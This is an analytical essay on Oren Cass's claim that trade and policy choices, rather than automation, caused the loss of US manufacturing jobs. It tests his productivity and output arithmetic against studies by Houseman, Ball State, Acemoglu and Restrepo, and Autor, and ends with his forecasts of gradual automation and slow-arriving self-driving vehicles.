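# Oren Cass on automation and work in "The Once and Future Worker"

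## The book and its explanation of lost factory jobs

Encounter Books published Oren Cass's *The Once and Future Worker* in November 2018. Cass argues that American policymakers' choices over several decades led to stagnant wages, lost factory jobs and the withdrawal of many men from the labor force. He disagrees with the many economists and politicians who blamed automation, the use of technology to do work that people used to do.

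Cass directed domestic policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and wrote the book while he was a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. In 2020 he founded American Compass, a conservative think tank that questions free-market orthodoxy, and he is now its chief economist.

In his introduction to *The Once and Future Worker* (paperback edition, 2020), Oren Cass writes that economists and policymakers like to blame automation for the country's troubles, "but that is no explanation." Fear of automation was common when the book appeared, and Cass collected and rejected several prominent examples in a 2018 essay for *City Journal*, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, in 2017 described technology's reduction of the demand for labor as "one of the defining trends" of the past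 40 years. Barack Obama warned in his farewell address that automation would make many middle-class jobs obsolete. Elon Musk thought governments would probably end up paying a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

Cass's City Journal essay sets out his numbers at length. He repeated the analysis with slightly different periods and rates in a June 2019 *Issues 2020* brief (Cass, 2019). Judging by the summary in The Worthy House, the book makes a similar argument. The reviewer there, who employs several hundred people in working-class jobs, agreed with Cass about automation.

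### The widget factory

In *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you*, published in the Los Angeles Times in December 2018, Cass described a factory where ten people each make one widget a day. Their productivity doubles, so five people can now make what used to take ten. He asked whether the improvement destroyed five jobs, then pointed out that he had not said what the improvement was. The owners might have installed a robot, but they might instead have switched to materials that are easier to work with or trained the staff better, and nobody says that training destroys jobs.

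Cass treats automation as one source of productivity growth among several. In an interview about the book, he told The American Interest that machines doing work people used to do is "literally synonymous with productivity gains." On his view, anyone who objects to automation because fewer people can now do the same work must also object to better training and to most of what has raised wages over the past two centuries.

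What happens to the ten workers depends on how many widgets the factory goes on to make. If it still makes ten a day, five people lose their jobs. If it makes twenty, all ten stay. At fifteen it needs seven or eight. The general rule follows from a definition: employment equals output divided by output per worker. For small yearly changes, that gives

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth

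where productivity means output per worker. An industry whose output grows 3 percent a year while its productivity grows 2 percent adds about 1 percent to its workforce each year. Swap the two rates and it sheds about 1 percent.

A robot is like a training course in its effect on the number of jobs, but the comparison does not show who gets those jobs or what they pay, since a factory with a robot may need a technician where it once needed an assembler. Cass took up part of this problem in 2025, in American Compass' *Two Cheers for Automation*. He imagines a device that halves the labor needed to make a widget and asks how the savings are divided between wages, profits and the device's manufacturer. He also grants that the first decades of the Industrial Revolution brought extraordinary productivity gains and misery for the working class.

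Cass's main historical example is the period from 1947 to 1972, when output per hour across the US economy rose 99 percent, or about 2.8 percent a year. By the end, fifty people could do work that had taken a hundred at the start. In the terms of the automation debate, Cass says in City Journal, progress had wiped out half the economy's jobs. Yet the employed share of the population was no lower in 1972 than in 1947, and men's median income had risen 86 percent. Americans had used the gain to produce more. Vehicle sales doubled, and more than 85 percent of the cars and trucks still came from domestic plants. Airlines went from 13 million passengers in 1947 to 191 million in 1972, and many people no longer needed in older industries found work in businesses of that kind.

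### What changed in manufacturing

Cass's contention is that factories stopped turning higher productivity into higher output around 2000. His two sets of figures, as average yearly rates, are these:

| Period | Source | Productivity growth (output per worker) | Output growth | Output minus productivity | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | City Journal | 3.1% | 3.6% | +0.5 | 14 million to 17 million |
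| 2000–2016 | City Journal | 3.3% | 1.1% | −2.2 | 17 million to 12 million |
| 1947–1972 | Cass, 2019 brief | 3.4% | 4.2% | +0.8 | 14.3 million to 17.7 million |
| 1972–2000 | Cass, 2019 brief | 3.1% | 3.0% | −0.1 | between about 17 and 19 million throughout |
| 2000–2018 | Cass, 2019 brief | 3.1% | 1.3% | −1.8 | down by nearly 5 million |

The rule closely reproduces Cass's job totals. A shortfall of 2.2 percentage points a year, compounded over sixteen years, reduces 17 million jobs to 12 million. For 1950–2000, the half-point surplus gives nearly 18 million jobs, while Cass reports 17 million. Rounding explains the gap, because a small error in a yearly rate compounds over fifty years.

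This agreement is not evidence for his theory, however. In the 2019 brief, Cass calculated productivity by dividing the sector's inflation-adjusted value added (sales minus purchased inputs) by its number of employees. Output, productivity and employment therefore have to fit together whatever caused the job losses. The job counts themselves are sound. The Economic Policy Institute's *Supporting manufacturing employment* puts employment at roughly 17 to 19.5 million during the 35 years before the collapse.

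In the essay's figures, productivity growth hardly changes across the table's periods, from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, while output growth falls by more than two-thirds. Factories produced only 3 percent more in 2016 than in 2006, and Cass counts 32 single years between 1950 and 2000 in which output grew by more than that.

Cass then calculates what would have happened if output had kept growing at 3.6 percent a year after 2000 while productivity grew at its actual 3.3 percent. The workforce would have expanded by about 0.3 percent a year, from 17 million in 2000 to about 18 million in 2016, six million more than factories employed that year. The 2019 brief also gives a figure of six million extra jobs, for 2018, and notes that manufacturing employment would have been near its all-time high.

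The 18 million figure depends a good deal on the benchmark for output growth. To reach it, factories would have had to produce nearly 50 percent more in 2016 than they did. The 3.6 percent rate combines a very strong postwar quarter-century with a weaker period after it, which the brief reports separately. If output grows at the 1972–2000 rate of 3.0 percent, and the brief's productivity figure of 3.1 percent is kept, the calculation yields about 17 million jobs in 2018, roughly the number in 2000. On that benchmark, slow output growth still accounts for nearly all of the lost jobs, but the calculation no longer supports Cass's claim that factories would have needed more workers than before.

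The arithmetic also cannot show why output stalled, or whether it would have grown as fast without the productivity gains. Later work does support Cass's narrower point that the problem was output. *What We Can Learn from the Long History of Manufacturing Employment* (Bernstein and Posthumus, 2025) traces the lost jobs largely to declining domestic output.

### The slowdown in productivity

Cass also argues that economy-wide productivity growth has slowed. According to the figures in City Journal, productivity grew 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century and 1.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2016. Within the later period, growth slowed quickly, from 3.2 percent a year in 2000–2005 to 1.9 percent in 2005–2010 and 0.7 percent in 2010–2015. In 2016, productivity fell for the first time since the early 1980s.

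In his Los Angeles Times op-ed, Cass converts these rates into numbers of workers. If productivity grows 2.1 percent a year, eight people can produce after a decade what took ten at the start. By the same calculation, the work still takes more than nine people if growth is 0.7 percent. Cass concludes that technology is "wiping out fewer jobs than ever." The only statistical argument in the book's introduction against blaming automation for lost jobs is "declining productivity growth," with no mention of factory output.

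In manufacturing, output per worker grew slightly faster over 2000–2016 as a whole than in the previous half-century, while output growth slowed. Cass moves freely between claims about productivity and claims about output. In one answer in the American Interest interview, he says both that productivity gains have slowed and that the country has stopped increasing the amount it makes. A listener could easily conclude that factory productivity was growing more slowly just as factories were shedding workers.

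Manufacturing productivity did stagnate later. Cass notes in City Journal that it grew by less than 1 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, which he calls "unprecedented stagnancy." It has since declined. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, find that it grew 3.3 percent a year from 1987 to 2010 and fell 0.3 percent a year from 2010 to 2023. Cass advises readers of American Compass to tell the next economist they meet that American factories need more workers than in 2011 to produce the same output, and to have the official data ready.

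The stagnation after 2010 complicates his sixteen-year average. If output per worker rose 3.3 percent a year over 2000–2016 but less than 1 percent a year after 2010, it must have risen by at least 4.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, well above any earlier rate Cass gives. He does not state whether both figures use the same measure, and he acknowledges that results vary with the measure. Factory jobs also disappeared in that decade, falling from over 17 million in 2000 to just over 11 million in 2010, before rising slowly to 12.9 million in early 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Even the economy-wide rate for 2000–2005 was 50 percent higher than the postwar average. Cass is right that productivity did not surge over the period as a whole, but judging by his own numbers, it may have surged in the decade when factories shed their workers, while output grew very weakly.

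### Three signs of automation

Cass argues in City Journal that if machines were replacing people at an accelerating pace, productivity would be rising, capital investment would be heavy, and there would be fewer production workers for each manager. He finds none of these in the statistics.

Cass's evidence on productivity is the record just described. He concedes that output is hard to measure and that the errors could run in either direction. Statisticians may credit a chipmaker with doubling its output when it doubles the transistors on a chip, even though the typical user gets far less than twice the benefit. They may also miss most of the value of a smartphone that replaces a camera, a map, an encyclopedia and a music player. Cass answers that no measure makes recent productivity growth look better than past growth.

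On investment, Cass relies on Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, who found that growth in capital investment, particularly in information technology, had been slowing and was well below its pre-1990 levels. The 2019 brief adds that American manufacturers used about 200 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with 308 in Japan, 322 in Germany and 710 in South Korea. This is good evidence that the United States was behind, but weaker evidence about its pace of automation, since a country can trail its rivals and still be automating faster than it used to. Cass also cites labor-market churn, the rate at which jobs disappear from some occupations and appear in others. Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation put it at an all-time low, which is hard to reconcile with rapid automation in one trade after another.

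The ratio of production workers to managers is the most original of his tests. Robots on the shop floor should reduce the number of production workers but not managers. The ratio did fall during the postwar boom, when production and nonsupervisory workers went from 87 percent of manufacturing employment in 1947 to 76 percent in 1972, or from 6.8 per manager to 3.2. Their share was 71 percent in 1982 and still 70 percent in 2016, after a generation of computers and industrial robots. The brief extends the series to 2018, when there were 2.3 production workers per manager, compared with 2.6 in 1993. The ratio in retail also changed little, from 5.8 in 1993 to 5.9 in 2018.

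The ratio of line workers to managers therefore fell most when wages were rising and factories were full, and it barely changed during the years of collapse. Since the sector lost nearly a third of its jobs in those years, managers must have lost jobs at about the same rate as the people they supervised. Closing whole plants would have that effect, but so would software that cut office jobs as fast as robots cut assembly-line jobs, and the ratio alone can't show which happened. Cass also cites statistical studies of industrial robots and of Chinese imports, most of which he reads as finding little or no overall job loss from technology.

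### The policies Cass blames

Cass sets automation aside and blames government for the stall in output. He faults both parties, and Axios' *The problem with work* (2018) reported that his solution amounted to throwing out their long-standing economic policies.

Cass considers trade the most important cause of lost factory jobs. In City Journal, he calls automation the dog that has not barked and trade the one "barking loudly." He objects to imbalanced trade, in which Americans buy from abroad what they once made at home but foreigners do not buy correspondingly more American goods. Consumption then rises while domestic output does not. In *The Working Hypothesis*, a draft excerpt from the book, Cass gives the example of China sending $50 billion worth of electronics to the United States and taking $50 billion of Treasury bonds in return. American consumers have their electronics, but production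 is lower and the government owes more. Had China bought $50 billion of American goods instead, workers would have faced both new competition and new demand. In the book's introduction, he makes a similar complaint about immigration, which he says added millions of workers to the supply of low-wage labor while free trade added billions.

Cass argues that environmental rules discouraged firms from building at all. The City Journal essay cites studies of the Clean Air Act which found that its stricter requirements for polluted regions eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs, slowed the creation of new plants by 26 to 45 percent and cut the sector's profitability by 9 percent. In a talk at the book's launch (American Compass, *Oren Cass discusses his book, The Once and Future Worker*), he attacked the accounting behind such rules. He said regulators compare the dollar value they put on cleaner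 air with the price of pollution-control equipment, but leave out lost jobs and investment. He pointed to struggling towns that offer tax breaks to heavy industry as a sign that their residents weigh jobs and investment against clean air differently than regulators do.

Cass objects that the education system prepares everyone for college when most Americans do not earn even a community college degree. Public money goes to students already headed for higher wages, while vocational training has withered. He also blames the safety net for discouraging people without degrees from working, since benefits available to able-bodied men make a job less necessary and shrink when the recipient takes one.

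Cass argues that payroll taxes and workplace rules raised the cost of hiring low-wage workers from the 1960s onward, and that union demands then added to it. He notes that over four decades manufacturing lost more unionized jobs than it lost jobs overall, because nonunion factories added workers. He still wants workers to be organized, but would amend the National Labor Relations Act, the 1930s statute that governs private-sector unions, because it forbids most cooperation between management and employees outside a formal union.

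Some of these causes fit the timing of the factory losses better than others. Most of the labor and environmental rules were in place by the end of the 1970s, yet by the brief's figures manufacturing output still grew 3.0 percent a year from 1972 to 2000. Schooling and welfare mainly affect who is able and willing to work, so they explain why men are out of work better than why plants are idle. Trade matches the break around 2000 much more closely, and Gordon and Ryu also attribute the end of output growth in that year to imports. In the City Journal essay, Cass does not estimate how much of the missing output each policy accounts for.

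## The dispute over whether automation or trade cost the factory jobs

When Cass's book appeared, newspapers often reported that economists agreed on the opposite account, in which American factories were producing more than ever and machines had taken the jobs. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, describes this view and argues that it rests on a misreading of the statistics. Her work undermines the usual argument that automation took the jobs, but it also raises problems for Cass's account.

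### The case for technology

The most quoted figure comes from the Ball State University economists Hicks and Devaraj (2015). In *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, they attributed 87.8 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and 13.4 percent to trade, with growing domestic demand offsetting 1.2 percent. They treated factory employment as the result of domestic demand, trade and output per worker, and estimated the effect of each. To illustrate the role of productivity, they calculated how many workers factories would have needed to produce 2010 output at 2000 productivity levels. Their text gives 20.9 million and their table 20.3 million, while actual employment was 12.1 million.

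Hicks and Devaraj attribute a small share of the losses to trade, about 750,000 factory jobs, or 1.6 million jobs once they add work elsewhere that depended on those factories. Research on imports by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which used a very different method, supports this estimate. Hicks and Devaraj calculate that its result implies 1.4 to 1.7 million jobs lost over the same decade. The McKinsey Global Institute attributed 3.7 million of the 5.8 million jobs lost in 2000–2010 to productivity, 1.3 million to trade and offshoring, and more than 700,000 to falling demand and other factors.

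A reviewer of Cass's book in the Cato Institute's *Cato Journal* in 2020 thought Cass was far too relaxed about technology, which the reviewer considered much more disruptive than trade or immigration. The reviewer cited the Ball State work as showing that automation accounted for the large majority of lost factory jobs.

The economist Scott Sumner made a broader argument on Econlib in November 2018. He wrote that manufacturing output had nearly doubled over 30 years while employment fell from 17.5 million to 12.4 million, so each worker was producing more than two and a half times as much as before. He added that factory jobs were disappearing around the world, which trade could not explain because the world as a whole has no outside trading partner.

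Sumner was responding to a summary of the book, not the book itself. Hammond (2018) had written in *Oren Cass's Labor Theory of Value* that Cass showed that manufacturing productivity had "essentially stagnated." Cass's figures show stagnation only after 2010, so Sumner and Cass disagree less about the longer record than the exchange suggests.

Farming is the best precedent for Sumner's argument. *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that agriculture employed 80 percent of American workers in 1800, 40 percent in 1900 and just over 1 percent in 2019. People can eat only so much, so once farms became productive enough, they needed fewer workers. If demand for manufactured goods also has a limit, rising productivity will eventually reduce factory employment even without imports.

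### How much should factories have produced?

Cass replies in City Journal that, by Ball State's method, automation would appear to have destroyed jobs in any decade. At 1960 productivity, factories would have needed 25 million workers to make what 18 million made in 1970. By this reasoning, automation destroyed seven million jobs in the 1960s, yet factory employment rose because output grew 62 percent. Campbell (2017) makes the same objection in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, calculating that factory employment would have risen 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 without productivity growth.

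Hicks and Devaraj had anticipated much of this. They wrote that their 20.9 million figure was only an illustration, because without higher productivity people would not have bought as many goods. But they left this caution out of their summary, where they attributed almost 88 percent of the losses to productivity.

The objection shows that the method cannot identify what changed after 2000, but it does not rule out productivity growth as a cause of the job losses. Ball State's figures imply that output rose about 14 percent in the decade while output per worker rose 67.5 percent, or 5.3 percent a year. That is much faster than the 3.1 percent Cass gives for the previous half-century, and it fits the surge that his own numbers imply for those years. McKinsey describes its largest category as jobs lost because productivity growth "outpaced output growth." Cass describes the problem the same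 way, but he attributes the gap to weak output growth, while McKinsey attributes it to productivity. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how much factories would otherwise have produced.

Cass's figure of 18 million jobs depends on his benchmark of 3.6 percent annual growth, the rate from 1950 to 2000. There are good reasons to think that rate is too high for a country that keeps getting richer. In the data Houseman uses, Americans' consumption of manufactured goods grew more slowly than their consumption of services before 2000, as one would expect if people spend more of their additional income on health care, travel and schooling as they get richer.

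After 2000, however, consumption of goods grew faster than consumption of services. Americans were still buying more manufactured goods when their factories stalled, but a growing share of those goods came from abroad. This supports Cass on the years that matter most to his argument. It does not justify his full 3.6 percent, because people bought more partly because imports were cheap, and American factories would not have made all of those sales at American prices.

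Sumner's point about the rest of the world also needs qualifying. Houseman cites a US International Trade Commission analysis of the five leading manufacturing economies between 1998 and 2014. Factory employment grew significantly in China and South Korea but fell almost 9 percent in Germany, where the working-age population also shrank. Japan's percentage loss was similar to America's, but its working-age population fell by over 9 percent while America's grew by more than 16 percent. Technology available everywhere does not easily explain why the United States did so much worse than Germany.

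### The computer problem

Both Ball State and Sumner rely on official measures of real output, and Houseman shows that the computer industry distorts them. Suppose buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new computer because it is faster than last year's model. Statisticians then count 100 new computers as 115 old ones. Houseman thinks they are right to adjust for quality, but the adjustment means that measured output can soar while factories make the same number of computers or fewer.

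Computers and electronics account for only about 13 percent of manufacturing value added, but the industry's real output rose 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016. Output rose 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing and 169 percent in the rest of the private sector. The table shows manufacturing's growth rate as a percentage of the private sector's, first with the computer industry and then with it removed from both.

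| Period | With computers | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

These figures seriously undermine the Ball State estimate. Of its 8.2 million jobs "not filled due to productivity," 3.9 million are in computers and electronics, an industry that lost about 700,000. Houseman calls the claim absurd, since a better computer does not take fewer people to build. Sumner's near-doubling of output has the same weakness. Houseman also repeats the standard calculation of why factory employment grew more slowly than total private employment from 1977 to 2016. When computers are excluded, the share of the gap explained by faster productivity growth falls from 85 percent to 39 percent, and slow output growth accounts for the rest.

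Outside computers, factory output grew only about 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2016, well below the 1.1 percent Cass reports for the whole sector. This seems to strongly support his argument, but the timing doesn't fit it well. Non-computer output grew 1.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, about the same rate as from 1979 to 2000, yet factories lost 3.4 million jobs in those seven years, a fifth of the total. If jobs outside computers fell at roughly the sector's pace, output per worker there must have risen by more than 4 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent before 2000. Much of the job loss therefore came before the stall in non-computer output, which fell more than 6 percent between 2007 and 2016.

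Houseman responds that output per worker is a poor measure of automation. Car plants built almost 5 percent fewer vehicles each year from 2000 to 2007, while the industry's measured real output rose about 3.5 percent a year. She suggests that statistical adjustments for quality explain part of the difference, and that companies may also have moved some assembly and parts production abroad.

Her furniture industry example, taken from a study by Thomas Holmes, shows how imports can look like productivity growth. Wooden bedroom and dining furniture requires a lot of skilled handwork and is hard to automate. When Asian imports surged, most of the large American plants closed, and the industry's employment halved between 1997 and 2007. Holmes looked at two very large plants that survived. One made furniture for customers to assemble themselves and had mechanized its finishing. The other imported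 all its wooden furniture from China. When labor-intensive plants close and others shift their labor-intensive work to customers or foreign producers, average output per worker rises even without new robots.

Houseman's evidence thus supports Cass's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. Cass divides the change in jobs into a part due to productivity and a part due to output, and looks for the damage from trade in the output part, but some of that damage is in the productivity part as well.

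Houseman's series also bears on the environmental laws Cass blames. When computers are excluded, the slowdown begins around 1979, closer to the regulations of the 1970s than to Cass's break in 2000. But the slowdown had other causes, including excess steel capacity worldwide and the movement of clothing production to poorer countries. The timing of the 1970s laws also doesn't fit a collapse after 2000. Factory employment would have risen slightly in the 1990s, by one estimate Houseman cites, if temporary agency workers counted as factory employees. Cass could argue that regulation became much more harmful once China offered companies another place to build. In that case, the change was the opening of trade, and regulation made its effects worse.

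### What the studies of robots and imports found

To go beyond the accounting, economists have compared industries and places with different exposure to robots and imports. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) used data on robot adoption by industry in seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007. Because firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect employment, Graetz and Michaels relied on differences in how well robots suited each industry's tasks. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labor productivity. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. Cass cites the 2015 version, in which Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total hours and some evidence of fewer hours for low- and middle-skilled workers.

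Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, reached a gloomier result for the United States. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the national spread of robots in each industry. American firms might have adopted robots because their industries were already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. Zones with more exposure had larger declines in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007, though their trends had not differed before 1990. Exposure to robots was almost unrelated to exposure to Chinese imports, so the two effects are easier to separate.

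In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots had eliminated 360,000 to 670,000 jobs nationally. In the published version (2020), they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. According to MIT Sloan, that amounts to about 400,000 jobs, near the bottom of the earlier range.

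In City Journal, Cass takes the 2017 range of job losses, assigns half of them to manufacturing and spreads them over 17 years. He gets a loss of about 15,000 factory jobs a year, or 0.1 percent of manufacturing employment. At that rate, he says, robots would take a century to eliminate as many factory jobs as disappeared in 2001 alone.

The calculation is fair for robots, but robots are only one kind of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition leaves out software and single-purpose machines, but they tested other measures of computer equipment and capital and found no similar harm. Their national totals also depend on a model of trade between zones, because comparing zones shows only how much worse the more exposed ones did than the less exposed ones.

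David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had already used a similar design to study Chinese imports. They compared commuting zones whose industries faced more competition from China with those whose industries faced less. The job losses from that competition are now known as the China shock. Houseman summarizes their 2013 paper as finding that Chinese imports explain about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. Cass puts the annual job losses from Chinese trade at five times those from robots.

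In 2015 the same three economists directly compared the effects of trade and technology. Places with many routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate, had no net loss of employment, although the kinds of jobs changed. The effect of automation on factory work was strongest in the 1980s and had faded by the 2000s. This study is probably the best evidence for Cass, because it covers the timing of automation's effects as well as their size.

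A quarter is still far less than the whole, and some of the other trade estimates overlap with it. Campbell attributes 1.5 million lost factory jobs between 1995 and 2008 to the rise of the dollar, which made American goods more expensive. Another study attributes 13 percent of the decline from 1993 to 2011 to multinational companies buying components abroad. In 2000, Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, which removed a threat of tariffs. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that industries lost more jobs where that threat had been larger, and that the change encouraged some American firms to invest in labor-saving technology. Both trade and automation explain the loss of a job to a machine that a firm bought to survive Chinese competition.

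In *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018) find evidence that both trade and technology contributed to the decline, and they stress how hard it is to estimate each one's total contribution. The evidence favors trade as the larger cause of the sudden losses after 2000, but it does not support Cass's description of automation as a "distraction."

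### What happens to the town

Cass also argues that losing a job to trade is worse for a community than losing one to automation. He writes in City Journal that the plant is gone when production moves overseas, whereas an automated plant is still open, probably producing more, and its remaining workers may earn more. New technicians may also move in and spend money locally.

Sumner replies on Econlib that new technology often closes old plants. Coal mining employs a tiny fraction of the people it did a century ago, although the United States exports more coal than it imports. Huge machines now dig seams near the surface in Wyoming, which gained few jobs while West Virginia lost many. In steel, old urban mills shut down as companies such as Nucor built electric arc furnaces in rural areas. Carmakers closed plants in Michigan and opened new ones in Tennessee, Alabama and South Carolina.

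Coal and steel are good counterexamples, but cars are a weaker one because foreign carmakers' southern plants were also nonunion. When a reader raised this, Sumner agreed that unions were part of the explanation but replied that union work rules affect productivity too.

The robot research challenges Cass's argument more than Sumner's examples do. In the 2017 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot reduced employment in its commuting zone by about six jobs. Employment also fell in construction, retail and business services, perhaps because laid-off workers had less to spend. No education group gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees. Cass's picture of an automated plant attracting well-paid professionals does not match the average result, though it may be accurate in some towns.

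His distinction works better as one about speed. In *Oren Cass* (Bateman and Cass, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Cass says that technology does not shut things down overnight, as the China shock did, because companies need a long time to install it and make it profitable. The number of American manufacturing establishments fell 22 percent between 2000 and 2014. Research that Houseman reviews shows that workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs still earn about 20 percent less 15 to 20 years later, and that local economies recover much more easily from small setbacks than from large ones.

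Autor takes a similar view. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Mounk asked him whether automation might have taken some of the jobs anyway. Autor replied that labor-intensive factory work would have faded over a couple of decades, but that manufacturing instead lost about four million jobs in seven years, an important part of them because of China. He also described recent work by Amy Finkelstein, which links factory job losses during the China shock and after the North American Free Trade Agreement to higher death rates among non-elderly men, but finds no such link for job losses outside manufacturing.

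### Tariffs and the prospects for factory jobs

The United States imposed tariffs on steel, aluminum and many Chinese goods in 2018 and much broader ones in 2025. Cass's theory predicts that if such measures bring trade closer to balance, factory output will rise and factory employment will rise with it.

The record after 2018 gives this only slight support. Factory employment rose from the 12.4 million Sumner cited that year to 12.9 million in early 2023, by the Economic Policy Institute's count. But the increase began well before the tariffs, and a pandemic interrupted it. Gordon and Ryu found that productivity was slipping over the same period, so factories could add half a million workers with very little growth in output, which is not the industrial revival Cass had in mind.

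The tariffs of 2025 are a larger test, but a very recent one. In the February 2026 podcast, Cass said that imports from China had already fallen substantially and that the adjustment had been much less painful than economists predicted. He expects domestic investment to rise first and new factories to follow, and he says that problems 30 or 40 years in the making will outlast a single presidential term. Lower imports from China do not prove that American production has increased because, as Cass notes, other countries can supply many of the same goods. If they do, the factory jobs will be in those countries.

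Autor, whose research did much to establish the harm from Chinese imports, told Mounk that the tariffs were a terrible answer to the right question. He doesn't think making tube socks or assembling iPhones in America would be high-paid work, and would rather support industries such as semiconductors, robotics and electric vehicles. He also blames uncertainty over tariffs and other policies for weaker job growth. One can therefore accept nearly all of Cass's case about the China shock and still doubt that tariffs will reverse the damage.

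Even a successful policy might not bring back many jobs. Suresh Naidu, reviewing the book in the Boston Review, notes that manufacturing has been declining as a share of employment since the 1950s and produces a great deal of value per worker. He thinks it extremely unlikely that factories will employ a huge share of Americans in the near future. Houseman's figures support his view, with manufacturing falling from 35 percent of private-sector jobs in 1953 to just under 10 percent in 2016. If it had employed 18 million people in 2016, as in Cass's counterfactual, its share would have been only about 15 percent.

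## Cass's forecast of gradual automation and the record since 2018

Most Americans work outside factories, so even if Cass is right about manufacturing, machines could still displace many people in offices, shops and trucks. He forecast that this would happen slowly. He gave his reasons in the 2018 City Journal essay, repeated several in his brief *Automation Is Not What's Hurting Workers* (Cass, 2019), and returned to them in 2025, when the main worry was AI.

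### Why he expected no break with the past

Cass thinks people overrate new inventions because they take the old ones for granted. He writes in City Journal that robotics and AI are impressive, but so were electricity and the internal combustion engine. The economic historian Robert Gordon found that American output per person has not grown faster than 2.5 percent a year for any extended period in two centuries. Firms also tend to automate the easiest work first, so each further saving is harder to find. Cass concludes that technology has to advance ever faster just to keep productivity growth steady.

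New technology also takes decades to spread. Thomas Edison lit a bulb with power from his generating station in 1882, and forty years later fewer than 10 percent of American farms had electricity. Amazon took 18 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in sales, the same time Walmart took. The steel industry, a standard example of automation, needed 40 years to raise output per worker from 260 tons to 1,100, or less than 4 percent a year.

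Cass adds that machines can do only some of the tasks in most jobs, and that firms can adopt technology only as fast as workers learn to use it. A factory that replaces assemblers with technicians has to find the technicians, and training them can take years. He made the same point in *'The Future of Work' and 'Human + Machine' Review*, which the Wall Street Journal published shortly before his book appeared. In one of his examples, a manufacturer bought a $35,000 robot to run a press but laid nobody off, because the robot needed an operator. The firm then needed a maintenance technician too. Cass says the limit on how fast firms adopt technology holds "if firms need workers to make new technology function."

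He also concedes in City Journal that automation could be a real problem if it displaced workers much faster than they could find new roles. He saw no evidence of that in 2018.

### Counting jobs and counting tasks

The best-known forecast of mass automation came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that machines could do 47 percent of American jobs within "a decade or two." They rated some 700 occupations, assuming that a machine either could or could not do each one. Cass finds some of the ratings absurd. Tour guides and fashion models were among the easiest to automate, and school bus drivers ranked well ahead of other bus and truck drivers. A school bus follows a short, fixed route, but its driver also looks after the children, and Cass doubts that parents would lock 20 of them in a driverless vehicle for half an hour with no adult on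 board.

Researchers at the OECD looked instead at the tasks people do in each job and found that only 9 percent of US jobs were highly automatable. McKinsey estimated in 2017 that technology already demonstrated in laboratories could fully automate 5 percent of jobs and do at least 30 percent of the activities in 60 percent of jobs. It forecast that machines could do half of all tasks by 2055.

Suppose ten bookkeepers each spend half their time entering data, and software takes over the data entry. The software can't do any bookkeeper's whole job, so a count of fully automatable jobs gives zero, while a count of tasks gives half. But five bookkeepers can now do the work of ten, and the other five keep their jobs only if the firm finds more bookkeeping to do. The OECD's 9 percent is less reassuring than Cass makes it sound, because firms can cut jobs that machines can only partly do.

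Cass's calculation from McKinsey's forecast avoids this problem. If machines take over half of all work, productivity doubles. For it to double in the 38 years from 2017 to 2055, the yearly growth rate g has to satisfy (1 + g)³⁸ = 2, which gives about 1.8 percent. The same method works for Frey and Osborne's estimate. If 53 workers can do what 100 did, output per worker has risen 89 percent.

| Forecast or record | Rise in productivity | Years | Growth per year |
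|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1947–1972 | 99% | 25 | 2.8% |
| McKinsey: half of tasks by 2055 | 100% | 38 | 1.8% |
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs, over two decades | 89% | 20 | 3.2% |
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs, over one decade | 89% | 10 | 6.6% |

Even Frey and Osborne's figure, spread over two decades, implies productivity growth only a little faster than in the postwar boom. This arithmetic supports Cass's case better than his jokes about fashion models do. But a 38-year average can hide a sudden change. If productivity stood still for 28 years and then doubled in ten, it would grow 7.2 percent a year in those ten years, and the average would still be 1.8 percent. The date matters just as much. If machines could do half of all tasks by 2035, and firms adopted them immediately, productivity would grow 3.9 percent a year.

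Cass also expects firms to respond to cheaper work by doing more of it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and he writes in City Journal that teller employment "never even declined." That claim was already out of date in 2018. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, teller jobs peaked in 2007 and have since fallen by about half. Cass has a better example in retail, where he cites Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, who estimated that e-commerce created nearly 400,000 jobs outside the official retail count between 2007 and 2017, while traditional retail lost fewer than 100,000.

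### Self-driving vehicles

In the 2019 brief, Cass wrote that fully self-driving cars and trucks were "still decades away at least." He quoted people in the industry who had become more cautious. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

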